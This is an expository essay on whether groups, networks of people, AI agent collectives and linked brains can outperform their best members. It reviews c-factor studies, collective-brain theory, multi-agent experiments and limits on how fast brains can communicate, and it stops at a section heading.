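*Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) challenged the claim about individual intelligence. Its three studies, with a total of 106 groups, did find a general factor, but members' IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither the proportion of women nor equal turn-taking had a significant effect.

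The choice of tasks probably explains much of this disagreement. The groups in the 2010 study had to type a text and plan a shopping trip, while Bates and Gupta relied more on problems like those in IQ tests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, found the same contrast within one experiment. The members' average IQ correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on a test of visual patterns, but at only 0.24 with its total score on five varied tests. IQ seems to matter most when the group's task resembles the test used to measure it.

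The largest study in favour of the c factor is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* by Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor that also predicted performance on other tasks. The best predictor of this factor was how well members worked together, which was about twice as important as their individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But Rowe and colleagues object that all 22 studies came from the same research team, that only about half had been published, and that the analysis left out other researchers' work, most of which differs from the team's findings.

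In *g versus c* (2021), Rowe, Hattie and Hester did include other researchers' work. They found that every attempt by Woolley or her co-authors to reproduce the c factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had wholly or partly failed. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes one of these failures, which is especially relevant here because the groups worked online. However, that experiment used only three main tasks, which Rowe and colleagues doubt were good tests of ability. Woolley's team, by contrast, had found the factor in groups that communicated by text.

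Rowe and colleagues also combined eight samples, with 857 groups, to see how well c predicted performance on later tasks. The correlation was 0.26, so c accounted for about 7% of the differences between groups. Members' average IQ correlated only 0.06 with later performance, but that figure came from just five samples. Three older reviews, covering much more research, found a correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, about the same as for c. Around 80% of the studies were too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

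That problem also affects the critics. In the 2024 experiment, 85 students worked in 29 groups, and a model with two factors fitted the scores better than a model with one. The two factors resembled reasoning and acquired knowledge, which are commonly distinguished in individual intelligence. But even the two-factor model fitted poorly, and 29 groups are too few to settle how many factors there are. The scores didn't predict how well groups would rank equipment for an imaginary emergency on the Moon. They did correlate with marks for group assignments at university (0.47), though only 30 students supplied their marks.

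Two members of the original team's later collaboration now favour a more complex model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the same 22 studies and found that a model with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, fitted better than the alternatives. It worked especially well for groups that had been together for some time. The model is hierarchical, so it still allows for a general ability above the three factors. Groups probably do differ somewhat consistently from one another, but the single c factor looks weaker and more dependent on the choice of tasks than it did in 2010.

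### From six people to eight billion

Even a well-established c factor would not show whether groups outperform their best members, because it compares groups with other groups. Some groups could consistently do better than others while every group did worse than its cleverest member.

Experiments on small groups provide very little evidence about humanity as a whole. The studies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed used groups of two to six people, usually for an hour or two. Six people can all hear one another, and in an hour-long discussion each can speak for ten minutes. A thousand people would get 3.6 seconds each. They could form almost 500,000 different pairs, compared with 15 in a group of six, so most pairs would never exchange a word. A large network needs specialists, records, editors and rules about who decides what, and the experiments included almost none of these. A group's skill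 at taking turns in conversation may have little to do with its ability to design such institutions.

Researchers can estimate a c factor only by comparing many groups, and there is only one humanity. They could compare countries, companies or scientific fields instead, but these differ greatly in wealth and education as well as in how well their members work together.

### Large groups at work

Case studies of large groups are more relevant, although they lack the controls of an experiment. In 1999, Kasparov played a chess game against "the World", which Yudkowsky cited as evidence against groups. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and they had 24 hours to choose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had put more effort into this game than into any other.

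If the players had voted without working together, they would probably have lost quickly, because most of them were far weaker than a chess master. But Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who was one of their official advisers, gathered the best analysis from the online forum and from grandmasters at a chess school in St Petersburg, and most voters followed her recommendations. The World's strength therefore came from some people finding good ideas, others checking them, and someone organising the results. Kasparov read the forum during the game, so he could follow much of this.

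The World very likely played better than Krush would have alone. It is harder to say whether the team outperformed its best member, because some of the grandmasters who helped were stronger than she was, and many participants used chess programs.

The Polymath Project tried something similar in mathematics. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help him find a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem than the existing one. Roughly, the theorem states that in a version of noughts and crosses with enough dimensions, nobody can fill a fixed fraction of the squares without completing a line. After 37 days and about 800 mathematical comments from 27 people, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. This was remarkably fast, but the group was small, and much of the work came from a few leading mathematicians.

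A later Polymath project shows more clearly what groups add. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, the first such limit anyone had proved. A Polymath group improved his method and lowered the limit to 4,680 within months. James Maynard then found a different approach that lowered it to 600, and the group used his ideas to reach 246. Individuals made the conceptual advances, and the group developed them very well. That is roughly what the better-minds view predicts, although Zhang and Maynard both built on other people's published work.

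Foldit, a computer game that University of Washington researchers released in 2008, drew on people with much less training. Players fold a protein into the best shape they can find, and the program scores the result. In 2011, players took about three weeks to produce a model of an enzyme from a monkey virus. The model was good enough for scientists to work out the enzyme's structure, which they had been trying to do for more than a decade.

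The automatic score made this possible by letting a good answer from an unknown player stand out among thousands of bad ones. Foldit is partly a search for people with a rare talent, and it would have been useful even if players had never spoken to one another. But players also improved each other's models, so the result was not just the work of one gifted player. The advantage over computers didn't last. By 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments.

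Louis Rosenberg, who founded Unanimous AI in 2014 and sells the method, has made the most direct attempt to build a superintelligence out of people. In an article for VentureBeat, he describes an early version in which hundreds of people steered a single marker on a screen towards an answer. In 2016 a group predicted the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in the right order, at odds of 540 to 1. Rosenberg admits that this took some luck, and it's impossible to tell how much from a single winning bet.

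Rosenberg's newer system, Thinkscape, lets large groups talk. He thinks conversations work best with four to seven people, so the software divides participants into small chat rooms. An AI agent in each room passes on what people in a neighbouring room are saying. In one trial, 240 people guessed the number of gumballs in a photograph of a jar that held 659. They guessed first in a survey and then in a four-minute discussion among 47 small groups.

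| Method | Error in gumballs | Error as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 361 | 55% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4 version) | 279 | 42% |
| Average of the 240 guesses | 163 | 25% |
| Thinkscape discussion | 82 | 12% |

The survey result shows the limits of averaging. If the errors had been independent and equally likely in either direction, the average of 240 guesses should have been off by only about 23 gumballs. It was off by 163, which suggests that people made similar mistakes, and the discussion may have corrected some of them. But this was one jar, and testing the method properly would take many different questions. Rosenberg also compares the discussion with the average individual, not the best one. The 240 guesses were spread so widely that some were very probably off by less than 82.

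## Does adding people and connections make a group more intelligent?

Ten people can form 45 pairs, and ten thousand can form about 50 million. Because *n* people can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, the number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of people. This growth doesn't by itself show that a large enough network would become superintelligent.

But as a network grows, each member can follow a smaller share of it, because everyone's day stays the same length. If ten thousand people each post one message a day and a message takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes almost 28 hours. In a network of eight billion, one person would need about 15,000 years to give every other member one minute.

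### The collective brain

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics have developed the main theory of why a group's size and connections should matter. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that inventions come mainly from people copying one another, getting lucky and combining ideas from different places, rather than from a talented few. Over generations, people accumulate tools that nobody could have designed alone. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later statement of the theory, compares inventors to neurons because an invention doesn't depend on any particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron.

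Muthukrishna and Henrich think the rate of invention depends on how sociable people are, how accurately they learn from one another, and how much their ideas and practices vary. LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) quotes Muthukrishna's advice that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". This is almost the opposite of the better-minds view, although their theory also depends on individual brains, which they think evolved mainly to learn from others.

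A group can know more than any of its members. BaYaka foragers in Central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, but no one person knows them all, according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*.

In 2004 Henrich published a model of how population size could affect skill. Everyone in each new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then a learner surpasses the teacher, and this happens more often when there are more learners. If *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how widely copies vary and *N* is the number of learners, the expected change in skill per generation is

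*β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*

Skill improves if the population is larger than e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) and declines if it is smaller. When *α* is five times *β*, the critical size is about 83 people. For a harder skill, with *α* ten times *β*, it is about 12,400.

Because of the logarithm, the benefit of adding people shrinks quickly. Growing from one thousand people to ten thousand speeds up improvement by the same amount as growing from one billion to ten billion. The model also assumes that every learner can find and watch the best teacher, which is far easier in a village than in a network of billions.

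### Fishing tools in the Pacific

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the theory in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish around the time of early European contact. They also counted the working parts in each tool. For example, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited crab trap has 16 (Ridley, *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*). The table shows five of the ten societies.

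| Islands | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,800 | High | 43 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 |

In a comparison of ten island societies, Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five times as many kinds of tool. At that rate, a society needs ten times the population to have twice as many kinds of tool. Contact with other islands seems to help as well, since Yap had more contact than Santa Cruz and many more kinds of tool, with only slightly more people. But the Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap and plenty of contact, yet fewer than half as many kinds of tool. One or two exceptions like this matter in a sample of only ten.

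*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) criticised both the model and the evidence. In small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, not from the best craftsman. If people copy only a parent, or whatever most others do, population size no longer affects skill in the model.

Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians seemed to lose complex technology after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and those were easy to make. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder to make.

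Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Only two found that population mattered. One was Kline and Boyd's, which Read (2012) disputes in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, arguing that the Pacific data don't support Henrich's model. The other covered farmers and herders. In the version of that analysis in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which used 40 societies, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the number of parts.

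Neither of the two studies allowed for specialisation. A large society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get better through practice, so its tools may be more complex because of this specialisation rather than because there are more people to copy. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) lists findings on both sides of the debate and mentions that population may matter more among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

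### Learning from one person or several

Experiments can isolate the effect of having more teachers. In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2013), Muthukrishna and colleagues asked people to recreate a picture with image-editing software and then write instructions for the next "generation". Some learners received the work of one predecessor and others the work of five. After ten generations, the people with five teachers were much more skilled.

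In a paper-plane experiment described in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, planes flew further over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. People with more predecessors had better planes to copy but still didn't benefit, possibly because they couldn't keep so many designs in mind. Those with one predecessor improved only about as much as people who practised alone. Extra predecessors evidently help only when learners can work out whom to copy and have enough time to study what that person did.

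### When people hear one another's answers

More communication can also make people's opinions too similar. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. Each student made five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing about the others' estimates for the other two. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with each other.

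Some guesses were far too high, so Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large numbers. For example, participants guessed Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The ordinary average of their first guesses was 2,644, and the geometric mean was 132.

When students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Someone who asked the group for advice would have seen a narrow range of confident answers and might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the truth lay near the middle.

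The study's title makes the result sound worse than it was. The squared error of a group's average guess equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140, their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. The variance is 900, and the average guess, 110, has a squared error of 100. So if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen. Listening to one another made the students' own guesses more accurate on average but barely improved their combined answer.

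Other research suggests that social influence can help or harm a group, depending on the circumstances. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced earlier experimental results with a mathematical model in which the effect depended on how diverse and accurate the group was at the start. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that groups became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. People who were badly wrong tended to change their estimates more than people who were nearly right, which pulled the average towards the truth. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

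### Keeping groups apart for a while

Letting everyone see everyone else's work may harm invention more than estimation. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students play a computer game in groups of six. The students mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus, and the best mixtures unlocked new ingredients. Two paths of discovery looked equally promising at first. After three discoveries on a path, players could advance only by combining discoveries from both paths.

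In half of the 24 groups, all six players could see one another's results after each of the 72 rounds. The other groups spent the first 36 rounds as three isolated pairs, and then players visited other pairs for a few rounds at a time.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 92% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33% | 67% |
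| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups did better early on because good mixtures spread quickly. But once someone made progress on one path, the others copied it, and nobody had much reason to start over on the other path, where scores were lower. These groups stopped improving after 35 rounds on average. Isolation didn't always help, since in three of the partly connected groups all the pairs happened to take the same path and had nothing to combine.

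Derex and Boyd designed the remedy game so that players had to combine two lines of work, but many problems don't require this. In 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that better-connected groups did better at searching a map for the most valuable spot. Derex and Boyd point out that players on the map could jump anywhere at any time, so a single lucky move could rescue a group that had settled on a poor spot. In the remedy game, a group that had neglected one line of work needed several discoveries to catch up.

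Small, isolated groups in real life also lose skills when the few people who have them die, whereas the game kept a record of discoveries. Derex and Boyd therefore expect some intermediate level of connection to be best. A later simulation, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), supports this, because culture accumulated most when populations were moderately fragmented. In another simulation, *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, denser connections made people more skilled at what they did but reduced the number of different things they did.

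These results pose a problem for the global-brain view. Heylighen expected fast worldwide communication to let one of several good options drive out the rest, and in the remedy game this stopped the fully connected groups from advancing. But the internet doesn't connect people as fully as the game did, because languages, specialist fields and trade secrets still keep many groups partly separate.

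### Two million AI agents

Researchers can test the effect of scale more directly with AI agents, because adding a million agents takes much less time than raising a million people. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether a large society of agents would outperform its best member without anyone organising it. They used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had more than two million members at the time.

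Their own agents posed as ordinary members and posted three kinds of task. The hardest came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many subjects. The next hardest were school arithmetic problems with the facts spread over several comments. For example, a post might ask how many points a basketball player scored in four years, while one comment gave the number of games per year and another the points per game. The easiest was to continue a count by adding one, two or three to the last number.

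| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% | Correct comments on 4 questions |
| Combine facts from comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Continue a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often powered Moltbook's agents, answered 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions correctly when working alone, compared with about 0.2% for Moltbook. But nearly all of this gap comes from questions that no agent on Moltbook tried to answer. On the 35 questions that received comments, Moltbook got four right and the two models got five and seven. That difference is too small to show that discussion made the agents worse.

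The discussion didn't seem to make them better either. Li and colleagues also judged each thread as a whole, in case several incomplete comments added up to an answer, but this didn't change any question from wrong to right. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, and many simply praised the question. When Li and colleagues removed the explicit answers and gave the remaining comments to nine AI models as hints, three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. No model's score changed by more than four questions.

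Li and colleagues blame extremely sparse and shallow interaction. Even popular posts on Moltbook, which attracted many separate replies, led to very few conversations. The arithmetic task supports this explanation, because the agents could combine information from several sources but rarely tried. Of the 12 comments that attempted a solution, 11 were correct.

The agents also had little reason to try. People scrolling through a social network would probably ignore most requests to continue a count, too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what two million agents could achieve on a shared project, but much stronger evidence against the idea that a network will "wake up" by itself once it has enough capable members.

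### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Five months later, OpenAI used far fewer agents to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The question was whether, under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

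OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate. Some groups tried to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well, and others tried to prove that they don't. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its Codex software to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the effort began. Another AI model then took 17 hours to write the proof in a form that a computer could check.

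This arrangement is much like the partly connected groups in the remedy game. The agents explored different paths in separate groups before OpenAI combined their findings.

The agents also talked surprisingly little. While working on Navier–Stokes, they produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) but sent only 2.7 million messages, or one for about every 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, at least 94% of the pairs never exchanged any. Sparse interaction therefore can't have been Moltbook's only problem. OpenAI's agents shared a goal, and their messages were more likely to be useful to the recipients.

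It is unclear how much the number of agents mattered. OpenAI used a new model much stronger than its public ones and didn't report whether 100 agents, or one, could have solved the same problem given more time. The approach also relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from unpublished work that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had done with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw it.

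### Controlled tests of agent teams

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of using a better model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same models and similar amounts of computation. On a financial analysis task that agents could easily divide up, a team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The teams used some of their computation to communicate, which left less for the task.

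Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Once one agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks alone, adding more agents usually brought little benefit or did harm. If this pattern holds for newer models, better individual agents will reduce the need for teams on ordinary tasks, and teams will be most useful on problems near the limit of what one agent can do.

In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Qian and colleagues built networks of more than a thousand agents. As the networks grew, the quality of the agents' work rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

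### Groups of people and AI

A network of people and AI might do better than either alone if each corrected the other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with AI systems older than today's chatbots. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

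Two of the experiments show why. In one, people identified birds in photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the other, people were right about whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People who were good at the task could tell when to overrule the AI, while those who were bad at it often overruled the AI when it was right. Human groups have the same difficulty recognising their experts.

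Doctors given access to GPT-4, a more modern system, had similar trouble using it well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Results are better for work that involves producing something. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 Procter & Gamble employees to develop ideas for new products. People who worked alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Pairs with AI scored only slightly higher on average than individuals with AI, but they were more likely to produce one of the very best ideas.

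If everyone consults the same AI, however, a society may lose some of the variety that makes its size useful. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) found that short stories were better when their writers could get ideas from AI, but also more alike. That is a fair exchange for someone who wants to write one good story, but a society looking for a new kind of story might prefer more variety, even if more of the stories were bad.

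### What organisation adds

Connected people still need a reason to send and read messages. In 2009 the American defence research agency DARPA placed ten red balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT won in under nine hours. It promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on. This gave people a reason to recruit others even if they never saw a balloon themselves. The payments could never total more than $4,000 per balloon, so the prize would cover them however long the chains of invitations became. A team from Georgia Tech found nine balloons after promising its winnings to charity, so the advantage of paying recruiters wasn't overwhelming.

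Organisation also determines which ideas a group takes seriously. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by encouraging some ways of forming beliefs and suppressing others. A court, for example, excludes rumours that would spread quickly through a crowd. So collective brain theorists don't think size and sociability are enough, and their theory is compatible with Moltbook's failure.

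But organisation also takes attention, because coordinators have to read what others produce. If each coordinator can follow ten people and passes a summary to the next level up, ten thousand people need four levels of coordination and eight billion need ten. If every summary keeps 90% of what matters, about 66% survives four levels and 35% survives ten. AI coordinators that could each follow a thousand people would reduce the levels needed for eight billion from ten to four.

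Summaries would lose unusual ideas more easily than common ones. A coordinator can easily recognise a point that hundreds of people have made, but may mistake an idea that only one person has had for an error. A large network is valuable partly because one of its members may have such an idea, so it needs some way to test unusual claims before its summaries leave them out.

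## Could many connected minds become one entity?

OpenAI's ten thousand agents solved a famous problem together, but that alone doesn't make them one entity. Vinge suggested that a network and its users might wake up as an "entity", a word that could mean at least three things here. A group is one agent if it forms judgements and pursues aims as a unit, as a court or a company may. It has one stream of thought if an idea that starts in one head can continue in another without anyone putting it into words. It is one conscious subject if, in the phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous, there is something it is like to be the group, beyond what it is like to be each of its members.

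### One agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed the best-known theory of group agents, apply the same definition to groups as to individuals. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) defines an agent as something with states that work like beliefs, states that work like desires, and the ability to act on both. A well-organised firm can meet this definition. A thermostat barely does, and describing it as an agent explains nothing that its wiring doesn't. Shoppers who happen to be in the same supermarket don't meet it, and neither do two people carrying a piano downstairs, whose own intentions explain everything they do together.

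List argues that group agents are real because economists' best theories treat each firm as a single decision-maker, and we should provisionally accept that whatever our best theories refer to exists. This is fairly weak support, since economists might treat firms that way only for convenience. Voting provides a better argument, because a group that votes can't always copy its members' opinions.

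*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives the example of three judges deciding whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if the original trial used inadmissible evidence or the appellant's confession was forced.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

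Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other, because most judges reject each ground for a retrial and most still favour a retrial. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If the court votes on the grounds and applies the law to the results, it refuses a retrial that two of its three judges favour. If it votes directly on the retrial, it orders one even though most judges reject each ground. The court can hold a consistent view on all three questions only by taking at least one position that most of its judges reject.

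A group's decision can even contradict a view that all its members share. Suppose there is a third possible ground for a retrial, such as a bribed juror, and each of the three judges accepts a different ground. All three want a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground, so a court that votes on the grounds separately refuses the retrial.

Large groups have the same problem. A policy may make sense only if two claims are both true. If 60% of voters accept each claim, and their views on one are unrelated to their views on the other, only 36% accept both. So most voters reject the policy even though most accept each claim. With millions of voters, this result is practically certain.

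The dilemma shows that ordinary voting can make a group's judgements differ from those of its members. Sceptics reply that the votes and the voting rule still determine the court's answer, so we don't need a separate agent to explain it. That seems right for a court that applies a fixed rule mechanically. It is less convincing for a court that notices a contradiction, decides which verdict to give up and treats that decision as binding in later cases, because that is much of what a consistent person does.

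However, the dilemma has nothing to do with intelligence. Three judges are enough to produce it, and the court may reason no better than any of them. It also arises only in a group that tries to reach common judgements. Governments and companies have procedures for turning their members' opinions into decisions and acting on them, but everyone on the internet, taken together, does not. By List's definition, humanity as a whole still looks more like the shoppers than the firm.

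### How much can pass between two minds?

Connected minds would probably need to communicate far more than conversation allows to share a single stream of thought. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared speech in 17 languages and found that it conveys about 39 bits per second on average. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate the rate of deliberate human behaviour at about 10 bits per second.

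They estimate that an expert typist produces 10 bits per second, because 120 words a minute is about ten characters a second and English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit. Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause, because people also take in information slowly. A champion at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

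By the same method, English speech at a comfortable pace carries 13 bits per second. Coupé and colleagues' figure of 39 is higher partly because they took less context into account when they measured how predictable speech is.

The two halves of a brain are much better connected, mainly by the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million nerve fibres. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as a whole person's behaviour. If each fibre carried that much, the bundle could carry about 2 billion bits per second. The true figure is probably lower, because many fibres carry overlapping signals.

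| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implant that decodes intended handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
| Speech, by Zheng and Meister's method | 13 |
| Speech, average of 17 languages | 39 |
| Optic nerve | up to about 100 million |
| Corpus callosum | up to about 2 billion |

On these figures, the halves of one brain might exchange 50 million times as much information as two people in conversation.

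### Connecting brains directly

Researchers have sent signals from one human brain to another, but much more slowly than people talk. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) connected people in groups of three to play a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see whether a falling block needed turning to fill a gap. Each answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, and electrodes on the scalp detected which one. The third player, the "receiver", couldn't see the gap. A magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head made them see a flash of light for "yes" or nothing for "no". The receiver then used the same kind of lights to choose whether to turn the block. The senders saw the choice and could send a correction before the block landed.

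Five groups played 16 games each and got 81% right on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. The software made one sender unreliable by reversing the correct answer in ten of the games, and receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender. Each sender could transmit at most one bit per round. How closely the players' decisions matched suggests that about a third of a bit got through from the reliable sender and a twentieth from the unreliable one.

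BrainNet worked without speech or hand movements, but the receivers didn't experience the senders' thoughts. The flash meant "turn the block" only because everyone had agreed on that beforehand, and a buzzer would have worked at least as well.

An experiment on rats came closer to pooling the work of several brains. Researchers connected the rats' brains through implanted electrodes, and together the brains solved a simple weather-forecasting problem using real data. The rats knew nothing about the problem or one another, and contributed much as neurons do, without understanding the result.

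The technology for linking human brains doesn't seem to have advanced much since. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes proposals for an "Internet of Brains" in which people would share their thinking over extremely fast wireless networks. But its example of brains working together is still a receiver who can't see the screen and relies on signals from other people.

Implants inside the skull can read brain activity in more detail. Zheng and Meister cite one from 2023 that decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by their method. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford decoded sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, they got about three-quarters of the words right in the best case. These implants could be very valuable to people who can't speak, but they aren't faster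 than ordinary conversation. They also send words to a computer, and nobody has an equally good way to put a sentence into another person's brain.

### Would faster links help?

Elon Musk has said that his implant company, Neuralink, aims to let people communicate with AI much faster than they can with their fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be fast enough. They think people feel their inner life is much richer than their speech because they could have any of a thousand thoughts in the next second, although they will have only one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around this speed limit.

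Others doubt that the figure covers everything that matters. Britton Sauerbrei, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), calls the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes, such as those used in walking. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a stake in the answer, objects that simple decision tasks leave out most of what a person sees and attends to.

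*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Boxuan Jiang, 2026) explains why better electrodes might not make communication faster. An implant may record a vast amount of brain activity, but software can interpret only some of it, and the person would endorse only some of that. A word may be active while the speaker is still choosing among several, or someone may prepare to say something and then decide not to. An implant that transmitted all of this would reveal more about the sender without necessarily communicating more of what they meant. Nobody has measured whether people have a faster hidden stream of ideas, so Jiang leaves that possibility open.

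Bostrom doubts that concepts could be sent between brains that store them differently. Skills would be hard to transmit for another reason. A pianist's brain has learned to control a particular pair of hands, so copying its activity into someone with different hands wouldn't make them a pianist.

The corpus callosum connects regions of the brain's two hemispheres that process many things in parallel, before a few of those things reach the slow, deliberate stage of thought, so it doesn't have to transmit finished thoughts. To give two people one stream of thought, engineers might have to join their brains at this earlier stage instead of just sending messages between them faster.

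Even if merging minds worked, the joint mind might get less done than its members did separately. Zheng and Meister point out that people can follow only one train of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one by one. Two grandmasters can examine two moves at once, but if their brains merged and the limit stayed the same, they could examine only one. Eight billion people thinking separately process about 80 billion bits per second in total, while a single mind with the same limit would process 10. The joint mind would have to think far better thoughts to make up for the difference, or escape the limit.

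### Divided brains and joined twins

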